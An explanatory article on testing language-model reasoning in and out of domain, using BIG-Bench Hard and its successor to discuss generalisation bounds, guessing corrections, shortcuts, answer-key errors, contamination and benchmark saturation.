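# In-domain and out-of-domain tests of reasoning in language models: BIG-Bench Hard and related suites

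## What counts as in-domain and out-of-domain

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model that scores well on a reasoning benchmark may have learned a way of reasoning that carries over to other kinds of question, or it may have learned to handle this kind of question and little else. To find out which, researchers compare the model's score on questions like those it trained on (an in-domain test) with its score on questions unlike them (an out-of-domain test). They have used BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 reasoning tasks, for both kinds of test.

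For example, in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to supply the next term of a number sequence. One sequence runs 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110, and the pattern (double, subtract 4, double, add 3) makes the next term 106. On 100 sequences kept out of training, accuracy rose from 32 percent to 78 percent. On a different kind of puzzle, which gives a list of logical rules and asks which conclusions are reachable and what must be true for each, accuracy rose only from 1.67 percent to 2.33 percent. A model of this size can do better on these puzzles, since a copy trained directly on them by the same method reached 39.67 percent. The sequence training helped more on a third task, finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, where accuracy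 rose from 14 percent to 25.67 percent.

### Training and prompting terms

Nearly every study of this kind starts from a pre-trained model, which has already learned to predict the next word in text from a large part of the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with a reference answer, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that answer.

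A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Researchers can ask for one in the prompt, or they can train the model on examples that include the reasoning steps as well as the result.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on text that a stronger "teacher" model wrote. In the number-sequence example, Llama was the student and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a larger model from Alibaba, was the teacher. Cao and colleagues sampled five worked solutions per question from Qwen and discarded only the very short ones, so the student also trained on some of the teacher's mistakes.

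In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely, so the model needs no reference text to copy. With verifiable rewards, the scoring rule is a program that checks whether the answer is right, for instance by running code against tests.

Prompting involves no training. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and its instructions, while a few-shot prompt also contains a few solved examples, from which the model can pick up the task and the answer format. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that unrepresentative or ambiguous examples may lead the model to use a shortcut.

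Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that contamination can let a model reach unrealistic scores by memorising. A contaminated test does not reliably measure in-domain or out-of-domain reasoning, because the model may recall the answers.

### Two distributions, a gap and a gain

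A distribution here means a source of questions together with how often each kind of question comes up. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs plus a rule that assigns the right answer to each input. A model learns from questions in the training distribution, and researchers score it on questions from the test distribution. A model's accuracy on a distribution is the probability that it correctly answers a question drawn from that distribution. Researchers can't measure this probability exactly, so they report the fraction correct on a finite sample.

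In-domain accuracy is a model's accuracy on questions from the same kinds of task as a stated training set. Out-of-domain accuracy is its accuracy on questions from tasks unlike those in the training set. Researchers usually measure in-domain accuracy by splitting one pool of questions at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Kearns traces this convention to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted it.

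Two subtractions follow, and much confusion comes from mixing them up:

- The gap is a model's in-domain accuracy minus its out-of-domain accuracy. It compares two tests at one moment.
- The gain is a model's accuracy on a test after some training minus its accuracy on the same test before. It compares two moments on one test.

When a domain contains several benchmarks, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages the gains on them, weighting each by the number of questions times the number of runs. A large benchmark therefore counts for more than a small one.

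### The classical bound, and why nobody can compute it here

Can accuracy on the old distribution predict accuracy on a new one? The standard theory of learning from the 1980s covers only the case where the two are the same. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, liken that case to a student who faces only the types of problem that the class covered. For differing distributions the classical result is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the error of a model $h$ on the old (source) domain and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error on the new (target) domain, where error is one minus accuracy. Then

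$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the error of the best single model for both domains, its errors on the two added together. The divergence $d$ depends on the class of models under consideration. Take any two models in the class and find how often they disagree on old data and how often they disagree on new data. Twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs, is $d$, which therefore lies between 0 and 2. (The version for finite samples has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

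Let $h^*$ be the best single model for both domains. On new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. By the definition of $d$, their rate of disagreement on new data exceeds their rate on old data by at most $d/2$. On old data they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. The error of $h$ on new data is therefore at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + d/2 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on old and new data. With an old error of 10 percent, a divergence $d$ of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 5 percent, the new error is at most 25 percent.

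A card game in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) shows the difference between the last two terms. The player must combine four cards, here 1, 3, K and 6, into an expression worth 24. K counts as 10 in training, where (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is a right answer, but as 13 in the out-of-domain test, where (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is a right answer. The prompt states K's value, so one model could in principle handle both rules, and any failure has to come from something other than $\lambda$. If the prompt left the value out, no single model could be right under both rules, and $\lambda$ would be large.

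The bound is therefore useful for sorting failures, but the calculation fails at every term for a model that trained on much of the web.

The first problem in applying Ben-David and colleagues' theorem to language models is measuring error on the original domain. The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels, whose mistakes can be counted. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next word, and there is no clear way to convert its error rate on that task into an error rate on a logic test. Developers also often don't disclose the training text.

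Ben-David and colleagues propose estimating the divergence by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it does, the larger the divergence. This requires samples of both and a class of models of limited complexity, and finding the best classifier exactly is intractable for most reasonable classes. The estimate may also be uninformative. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One possible classifier recognises cats whatever the pixel's colour, and another recognises cats when the pixel is red but reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow. The two agree on every training photo and disagree on every new photo with a yellow pixel. The divergence is therefore 2, its maximum, and the bound allows an error of 100 percent for a change that no one expects to matter in practice.

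The remaining term, $\lambda$, depends on the correct answers in the new domain and on the best model that could have been chosen. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists it as a term researchers cannot estimate. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, review the refinements since 2010 and conclude that existing theory of this type is insufficient for analysing pre-trained models. Some alternative measures of similarity go to infinity when the old and new data barely overlap.

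Aaronson and colleagues propose a different condition, under which a model will generalise if the old and new data roughly match on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, however much they differ on everything else. This covers the red pixel case, provided the learned rule ignores the pixel. But applying the condition to a large language model requires knowing which features its answers depend on, and that is usually in doubt.

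### Out-of-domain relative to what

No formula determines how far apart two sets of questions are, so researchers have to choose a reference point and state it. Three choices are common.

Most studies define in-domain relative to the fine-tuning set. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, defines in-distribution in a footnote as relative to the dataset of interest, not the pre-training data. Cao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues follow the same practice. The advantage is that researchers know what is in the fine-tuning set, but an "out-of-domain" question may still be entirely familiar to the model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, pre-training on a broad mixture of text helps by making many new tasks less unfamiliar, but it can also make a model look robust merely because a benchmark resembles text it was trained on.

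A stricter definition counts everything in the model's training data as in-domain. This is nearly unusable for a commercial model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided the difficulty by training a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. It then put single typos into a chosen share of the words. The model had seen essentially no typos in training, so the test was fully out-of-domain, though only for a toy model.

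The reference point can also be a family of tasks, in which case the label depends on how the families are defined. Hu and colleagues sort benchmarks into mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning (such as law, medicine and finance), and they count code as out-of-domain for a model trained on mathematics. They also group mathematics and code together as "structured" reasoning, and if they had used that broader family, the same score on the same test would have counted as in-domain. Similarly, BIG-Bench Hard is in-domain for a model fine-tuned on part of it but out-of-domain for one fine-tuned on competition mathematics.

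So a claim that a model "generalises out of domain" is incomplete until it names the set it is out of.

### Kinds of change

A test can also depart from its reference set in different ways. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) separates changes of task, length and format. Adding the mildest and the broadest cases gives five:

1. New questions from the same template, like the 100 unseen number sequences. This is ordinary in-domain testing, though even here small things matter. Kearns cites studies in which a paraphrase, or new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.
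2. Longer or harder questions of the same type. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using a 6 × 6 grid with one box. They tested on grids up to 10 × 10 with two boxes.
3. A new answer format. Lin and colleagues also kept the easy puzzles and renamed the moves, so that the prompt told the model to answer 1 for up, 2 for down and so on.
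4. A new task, such as going from number sequences to logic puzzles.
5. A new subject, such as going from mathematics to law.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, a new value for K falls between a format change and a new task. [Experiments can also test different degrees of distance](#) within one category.

The distinction matters because a model can fail each kind of out-of-domain test for a different reason, which a single average would hide. After supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, Lin and colleagues' Qwen model solved 98 percent of new puzzles of the trained kind, 19 percent of the hardest boards, and none once the moves had new names. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, success rose to 93 percent. The model could still plan, but it kept answering "up" and "down" regardless of the instructions.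 Training with constantly changing names for the moves raised success with numbered moves to 89 percent, but success on the hardest boards fell to 9 percent. Adding chains of thought to the varied prompts raised success on those boards to 40 percent.

### Why gains are the better guide

Consider an invented model with these scores, in percent:

| | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
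| Before training | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| After training | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Gain | 30 | 2 | |

Training raised the in-domain score by 30 points, from 40 to 70, and the out-of-domain score by only 2, from 60 to 62. Someone who sees only the final scores, which are 8 points apart, may conclude that the training taught something general, even though almost all of the improvement was in-domain.

The final gap misleads because it mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the tests. Before training, this model scored 20 points higher on the out-of-domain test. Subtracting each test's earlier score removes that head start. The gap moved from −20 to 8, so the model gained 28 points more on the in-domain test than on the out-of-domain test.

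Training can also lower a model's accuracy, which can't be seen from a final score alone. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate streets with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar directions from 80.8 percent to 1.3 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it from the same starting point to 91.8 percent. Lin and colleagues dispute the title's general claim and attribute much of the damage from supervised fine-tuning to prompts that never vary. Hu and colleagues found that 18 models trained with reinforcement learning gained an average of 2.87 points in-domain and lost an average of 3.19 points out-of-domain.

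Gains also have weaknesses as a measure. A model that starts at 95 percent can gain only 5 points, however much it learns. Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the invented gain of 2 could easily be due to chance. Measuring a gain also requires the model from before training and knowledge of the training data. Hu and colleagues started with 466 candidate models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and confirmed that 31 had been trained with reinforcement learning. Only 12 of those had published training data and met the study's requirements on size and starting model.

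## How BIG-Bench Hard is built and where its questions fail

BIG-Bench Hard comes from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), a public collection of 204 tasks for language models. According to Kearns, 450 authors from 132 institutions wrote those tasks, which range from physics and biology problems to logic puzzles and tests for social bias. Human raters attempted many of the tasks, so researchers could compare model and human scores.

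In 2022 Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, cut the collection down to tasks that models still did badly on. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules. A task dropped out if any of these held:

- It had more than three subtasks.
- It had fewer than 103 examples. (Three worked examples usually go into the prompt, which leaves at least 100 for scoring.)
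- It had no human score to compare with.
- Its scoring needed something other than multiple choice or an exact match with the reference answer.
- The best model on record had beaten the average human rater.

Twenty-three tasks remained. The last rule removed many of the others because the best models had by then beaten the average rater on 65 percent of BIG-bench tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023).

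"Hard" here means hard for the models of 2022, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, when they had to answer without writing out any steps. None of the selection rules concerns the quality of the questions, so a task could pass with ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a pattern that gives the answer away, as long as it was large and easy to score and no model had beaten the average person on it.

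### Why the counts differ

Some papers describe the suite as 23 tasks and others as 27. According to *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025), the difference arises because logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each have versions with three, five and seven objects. Counting these versions separately turns two tasks into six.

Suzgun and colleagues drew a random sample of up to 250 questions for each of the 27 subtasks. Only causal judgement (187), snarks (178) and penguins in a table (146) had fewer than 250 available, so the total is 6,511, as Kearns reports.

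A model's overall score on BIG-Bench Hard depends on whether researchers average over the benchmark's 23 tasks or 27 subtasks. Logical deduction and object tracking together make up 9 percent of the task average (2 of 23) but 22 percent of the subtask average (6 of 27). A model that is good at keeping track of swaps scores higher under the subtask average for the same answers.

The questions also vary between versions. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face, turned every question into multiple choice. Object counting originally required a number as the answer, but on the leaderboard it has up to 19 options. Some models on the leaderboard have no results for four of the tasks (closing a sequence of brackets, multistep arithmetic, spotting translation errors and sorting words), so Kearns uses the other 19 tasks. Published scores on the suite may not be comparable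 if they come from different versions.

### What the questions look like

According to *Watch Your Steps* (2024), about half of the tasks are algorithmic, meaning that a fixed procedure solves them once the model has extracted the facts from the question. The other half are language tasks, in which the individual steps require judgement. Some tasks mix the two, as *Chain of Code* (2023) points out. In object counting, for example, the sample question lists nine possessions, including a clarinet, a plum and a violin, and the model must recognize which are fruits and count them correctly (the answer is 6).

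Kearns reprints one question from each of 19 tasks. These five give a fair idea of the range.

In the web of lies task, the model must work out whether a person tells the truth. In the sample question, Fidel is known to be truthful. Jerry vouches for Fidel, and Vina vouches for Jerry. Millicent, however, claims that Vina lies, and Raymond claims that Millicent lies. The question is whether Raymond tells the truth. Fidel is truthful, so Jerry and Vina are too. Millicent is therefore lying, so Raymond is truthful and the answer is yes.

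One question in the tracking shuffled objects task asks which ball Bob has after three swaps. Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap first, so Claire has yellow and Alice has pink. Alice and Bob swap next, so Alice has blue and Bob has pink. Claire and Bob swap last, which leaves Bob with yellow. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong.

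In the geometric shapes task, the model has to name the shape drawn by a line of code in SVG, a web image format. "M 31,73" sets the starting point, and each "L" draws a straight line to a new point. The sample has eight such lines and ends where it began, so the shape is an octagon.

Snarks belongs to the language half of BIG-Bench Hard. Each question gives the model two nearly identical sentences, and the model must pick the sarcastic one. In one example, the sarcastic sentence is "Yes, because having interests and actively researching them is a huge waste", and the other ends in "deal" instead of "waste".

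Causal judgement is even further from a fixed procedure. In one question, a man with no experience of guns decides to shoot his neighbour. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. Did he shoot the neighbour intentionally? The answer key says "no", because the task is to predict how a typical person would reply. The key records opinion, so a reader who disagrees with it has not made a mistake in reasoning.

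### What chain-of-thought prompting changed

Suzgun and colleagues wrote a few-shot prompt for each task, with three worked examples that spell out a chain of thought. They compared these prompts with answer-only prompting, in which the model gives its answer directly.

Writing out the steps raised average scores, but not evenly across models or tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the 2022 results and found that Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, gained the most, while PaLM and InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, gained less. Nearly all of Codex's improvement came from the algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks the gains were mediocre, and some scores fell. This fits the sample questions. Writing down who holds which ball after each swap keeps a solver from losing track, but no similar list of intermediate results shows that a sentence is sarcastic.

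The next experiment tested whether the reasoning in the worked examples has to be right. Codex attempted every task with three kinds of prompt: answers only, sound reasoning, and reasoning deliberately spoiled while the final answers stayed correct. One spoiled example simplified a logical expression on the ground that English does not permit multiple negatives. Another went from "tomorrow is 11/12/2019" to "today is 11/12/2018". On average, sound reasoning scored highest, spoiled reasoning came close behind, and answers only scored lowest.

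While corrupting the prompts, they found that three of the published ones already contained errors. In multistep arithmetic, a worked example changed −41 to −61 without explanation, then gave −61 × −3 as 123. That product is 183, but 123 is the right answer because −41 × −3 is 123. In navigate, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the start, the example recorded a wrong position. The error in web of lies was only a misspelt name. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed all three errors.

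Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main source of the gain. That seems right, but the experiment was narrow, with one model and one spoiled version of each example. The spoiled examples also kept much that was correct. For example, the one for Boolean expressions still opened with the correct order of operations. The study varied the reasoning in the prompt, so it doesn't show how valid the model's own steps were. A model given a bad example may still work in steps and get those steps right.

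Few-shot prompting also makes in-domain and out-of-domain tests harder to tell apart, because a model that never trained on a task still sees three solved questions from it in the prompt. *Chain of Code* adds a stricter setting, cross-task prompting, in which the three solved examples come from different tasks than the question.

### Scores from guessing

Guessing produces higher scores on questions with fewer answer options. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder successor to the suite, 8 of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks have only two answers to choose from and 5 more have at most five. Kearns's table of option counts lists the eight as Boolean expressions, causal judgement, formal fallacies, hyperbaton (choosing the right order of adjectives), navigate, snarks, sports understanding and web of lies.

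Guessing scores 50 percent on each of eight tasks and at least 20 percent on each of another five. Even if it scored nothing on the other ten, it would average at least about 22 percent over all 23 tasks.

A simple correction removes this head start. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives

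$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

The corrected score is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The curve that Kearns fits to benchmark scores has the same guessing floor, and rearranging it yields the same fraction. An accuracy of 80 percent on a two-option subtask, where $c$ is 0.5, gives a corrected score of 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. The same accuracy on a subtask with eleven options, such as geometric shapes, where $c$ is about 0.09, gives 0.71/0.91, or 78 percent.

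The correction changes the picture for real models too. The researchers behind *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on the old suite without worked examples. Here are five of its scores with the correction applied, using Kearns's option counts:

| Task | Options | Accuracy (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 2 | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| Snarks | 2 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
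| Geometric shapes | 11 | 73.6 | 71.0 |
| Causal judgement | 2 | 65.2 | 30.4 |
| Disambiguation QA | 3 | 42.0 | 13.0 |

Accuracy on snarks is 12 points higher than on geometric shapes before the correction, but only 1 point higher after it. Accuracy on causal judgement is 8 points lower than on geometric shapes before the correction and 41 points lower after it.

The formula needs the right value of $c$, which can be hard to find. Kearns lists seven options for logical deduction, but that is the largest number. The task pools 250 questions with three options, 250 with five and 250 with seven, so blind guessing earns 22.5 percent, well above one in seven. The formula also assumes that the model guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out some options without solving the problem guesses better than that, so the corrected score still overstates its ability.

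### Shortcuts and short problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, says the problems in BIG-Bench Hard are designed to have no shortcuts and reward models that can plan and chain steps together. Some of the questions don't fit that description.

The clearest case is geometric shapes. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* points out that whenever the code contains exactly three "L" commands, the answer is a triangle. A model can learn this from the text without working out where any line goes. It could identify the octagon in the sample the same way, since that code has eight "L" commands. Counting solves much of a task that is meant to involve spatial reasoning, but not all of it. A kite and a rectangle both have four sides, so a model needs the coordinates to tell them apart.

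Other sample questions have a similar weakness. One date understanding question gives today's date as Christmas Eve 1937 and asks for the date ten days earlier. The model can subtract ten from 24, or it can notice that only one of the six options falls in 1937. In the temporal sequences sample, witnesses saw Emily at various places during the afternoon, and the model must find when she could have visited the museum. Three of the four time slots appear word for word in the witnesses' accounts. The fourth is the answer, so a model could find it by matching text. One sample per task isn't enough to tell how many of the questions have this weakness.

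Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. Web of lies can be solved by counting how often the word "lies" appears in the chain. If the count is even, the last person is truthful. This method is valid because each accusation of lying reverses the result. But a model that had learned only to count that word would fail if the puzzle said "never tells the truth" instead, or if the chain branched.

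If training raises a model's score on geometric shapes by 20 points, the model may have learned to follow lines through space or to count a letter, and the score would be the same either way. An out-of-domain test can help to separate the two, because better spatial reasoning might carry over to other tasks, while counting a letter would not.

The questions are also short. Their inputs average about 700 characters, a little more than 100 words, and many need only a few steps of reasoning. The suite therefore gives little information about how models handle long documents or long chains of argument, where an early error has many chances to spread. The successor suite has much longer inputs and requires much longer reasoning.

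### Wrong and ambiguous answers

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked the answer keys of fifteen well-known benchmarks and built cleaned versions they call "platinum" benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model answered differently from the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. The method can't catch a flawed question if every model agrees with the key, so the error counts are lower bounds.

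Three subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard were in the study, with 200 questions each:

| Subtask | Badly written | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (three objects) | 0 | 0 |
| Object counting | 9 (4.5%) | 0 |
| Navigate | 0 | 0 |

These rates are low. In a reading comprehension benchmark from the same study, Vendrow and colleagues found problems with about 30 percent of the questions. They say the logic questions had fewer problems because a program generated both the questions and the correct answers.

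That explanation is a reason for caution about the rest of the suite. The audit covered 600 of 6,511 questions, all from tasks where a program can write the questions. It left out the tasks on sarcasm, causal judgement, film recommendations and ambiguous pronouns, where people decided the right answers and where one would expect the errors to be.

There is scattered evidence that some questions are flawed. Disambiguation QA gives a sentence with a pronoun and asks whom it refers to, with "ambiguous" as one of the options. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose "ambiguous" more often than the answer key did, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* acknowledges that the model sometimes had good reason. For the sentence "Alex told us that they could not meet", it replied that "they" could be Alex or some other group, which is true. In several cases the model picked the expected answer when the instruction was reworded to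 tell it to try to resolve the pronoun first. The score of 42 percent therefore partly reflects how the model read the instruction.

Causal judgement has a related problem. The same researchers drew on MoCa, a set of 144 stories about causes that partly overlaps with the questions in BIG-Bench Hard. Twenty-five people had judged each story, and the majority view became the answer. For 46 of the stories, the "yes" and "no" votes were within 20 percentage points of each other. In one, two people set off a motion detector that needed only one person to trigger it. Fifteen people said the second person caused it to go off and ten disagreed, so the correct answer was recorded as "yes". A model that answers "no" is marked wrong even though it agrees with 40 percent of the people. Because the overlap is only partial, 46 in 144 isn't an error rate for BIG-Bench Hard, but it gives an idea of how divided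 people can be over such labels.

Two of the questions Kearns reprints have visible defects. One sports question asks whether it is plausible that Bam Adebayo scored a reverse layup in the Western Conference Finals, and the answer key gives "yes". When the suite came out, Adebayo had played only for Miami, an Eastern Conference team. The answer makes sense if "plausible" means that the move and the competition both belong to the player's sport, but a model that knows more about basketball could fairly answer "no". The film question should offer four films but lists five options, because the title *Tetsuo, the Ironman* was split into "Tetsuo" and "the Ironman". The correct film is still on the list, so the error matters little.

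Errors of this kind tend to persist because, as Land and Bikel (2026) observe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developers rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after its release, and later benchmarks copy them. Their method looks for mislabelled questions by finding those where stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones do. They applied it to seven benchmarks, but not to BIG-Bench Hard. A full audit of BIG-Bench Hard's language tasks would cost fairly little by the field's standards, and it would show how much of the remaining error comes from the models rather than the answer key.

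Even when the answer key is correct, a score can be wrong, because a program has to find the answer in the model's text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in models' reasoning and recorded whether their final answers were still right. Two people then checked a sample of 500 of the automatic verdicts. They agreed with every verdict about whether the final answer was wrong on grade-school mathematics and general knowledge, but with only 89.7 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. In 18 cases the program had marked a correct answer as wrong. In 15 of these it had mistaken a stray letter "A" in the text for the answer, and in the other three it had found no answer at all. The affected tasks have words or option letters as answers. Multistep arithmetic, where the answer is a number, was not affected.

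The OpenLLM Leaderboard avoided this failure by taking the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so there was no text to search. With this method, the model can't reason in writing before it answers, and written reasoning is what helped most on the algorithmic tasks.

### Contamination

BIG-bench is public, so its questions can end up in the text that developers collect for training. For this reason, the task files contain a "canary string", a long random identifier. Developers can search their data for the string and drop any document that contains it.

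The precaution did not always work. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. In 2024 a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Jozdien reported that the base version of GPT-4 could write out the canary string. The model must have seen the string in training, since it could hardly have guessed a long random identifier. But it may have learned the string from web pages that discuss the benchmark, without seeing any of the questions.

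Contamination of BIG-bench matters for BIG-Bench Hard because BIG-Bench Hard is a sample of it. A model that trained on BIG-bench files may have seen the exact questions on which researchers later test it. It may also have seen only other questions from the same tasks, since Suzgun and colleagues took no more than 250 from each subtask. In that case the model can't recall the answers, but the test is still in-domain. For a task like web of lies, where a program can write any number of variations on one pattern, training on other questions may help a model almost as much as memorising the answers.

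Neither disclosure shows how much any score rose as a result. One way to look for an effect is to check how often a model agrees with mistakes in the answer key. A model that has seen the key will agree with them, while a model that reasons its way to an answer should often disagree. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, against 38 percent for comparable models. They could not tell whether it had trained on the test questions or on data that resembled the benchmark. To run this check on BIG-Bench Hard, someone would first have to establish which of its labels are wrong.

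### Saturation

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90 percent on the suite, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model but not Google's strongest, averaged 85.2 percent over the 23 tasks without worked examples. It scored above 90 percent on 11 of them, including 100 percent on tracking shuffled objects.

Its weakest tasks were disambiguation QA (42.0 percent), spotting translation errors (62.8), closing brackets and causal judgement (both 65.2) and film recommendation (66.4). All but closing brackets are language tasks whose answer key depends on someone's judgement. A model that reasons better might gain little on them, because some of the points were lost on questions where reasonable people disagree.

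A benchmark score near the ceiling can hide real model failures as well as bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues describe how scores usually climb to between 90 and 95 percent, after which researchers blame label noise for the remaining errors and move on. But flaws in the questions caused only 24 percent of the errors that models made on the original object counting set. After Vendrow and colleagues removed every flawed question they had found, OpenAI's o1-preview still got 15 of the 191 questions wrong, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, got 10 wrong, though both models have long since been overtaken. GPT-4o correctly listed four carrots, three cauliflowers and seven single vegetables in one question, but gave the total as 15 instead of 14.

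Developers stopped including BIG-Bench Hard in reports on new models because a test on which every strong model scores above 90 percent can't rank them. The OpenLLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, and its maintainers explained that its six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, did not capture newer models' reasoning and agentic abilities. Researchers still use the suite for smaller open models, which have room to improve on it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) includes 6,509 BIG-Bench Hard questions in a study of six such models. Several fine-tuning studies that compare in-domain with out-of-domain scores train on one part of the suite and test on the other.

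## BIG-Bench Extra Hard and the choice of harder questions

Researchers at Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard in February 2025 to replace BIG-Bench Hard, on which models had little room left to improve. The new suite also has 23 tasks that a program can score, but it replaces each original task with a harder one that draws on similar skills. Twenty-two of the tasks have 200 questions each and the pronoun task has 120, for a total of 4,520. Inputs average roughly 4,200 characters, about six times longer than in the old suite, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers are about seven times longer. Random guessing scores 8.4 percent, compared with at least 22 percent on the old suite.

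Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 85.2 percent on the old tasks and 23.9 percent on the new ones. The designers changed different things in different tasks, and some of the changes have little to do with unfamiliarity. The drop therefore doesn't only reflect how poorly the model's reasoning carries over to unfamiliar questions.

### Three tasks before and after

In the old Boolean expressions task, the model had to say whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. The designers first tried longer expressions, but the model they were testing scored well at any length. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that its answers showed it writing one line of Python code to evaluate the whole expression. The designers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements. For example, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate, stands in for "True", and "24 - 2 is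 greater than 48 / 2" stands in for "False". In the final version, the model reads five such expressions and picks the only true one. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 97.6 percent on the old task to 27.0 percent on the new one, or from 95 percent to 9 percent with the earlier correction for guessing.

The old word sorting task used ordinary alphabetical order, but part of the new one changes the alphabet. One question moves "s" and "i" to the end, so its 17 words should finish with "va, sprue, subject, immemorial, interpretations". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote out the new alphabet correctly but then sorted the words by the old one, ending with "subject, trafficked, va". Its score fell from 84.8 percent on the old task to 26.0 percent on the new one. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban model made the same kind of mistake when it kept answering "up" and "down" after the prompt renamed the moves.

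A Dyck language is a set of correctly nested bracket sequences. The old task was to complete a sequence, such as ending "( < < > [ (" with ") ] > )". In the new task, the model reads a step-by-step solution to one of the old questions, written by Google's earlier model PaLM 2, and must give the number of the first wrong step or say that there is none. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65.2 percent on the old task and 14.0 percent on the new one. When a solution contained a mistake and Gemini misidentified the step, it always chose one after the first mistake. The same was true of 98.7 percent of such errors by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Later steps build on the first mistake, which may be why they look wrong too.

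The Boolean task blocks a tool, the sorting task changes a rule inside a familiar procedure, and the bracket task replaces solving with checking. Other tasks mostly became longer. The new shuffled objects task adds many swaps that cancel each other out. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 100 percent on the old version and 9.0 percent on the new one, where it ran out of space for its answer on a quarter of the questions. The fall from 85.2 to 23.9 percent averages over all these changes. It also isn't a gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, because neither suite is a known training set for the model.

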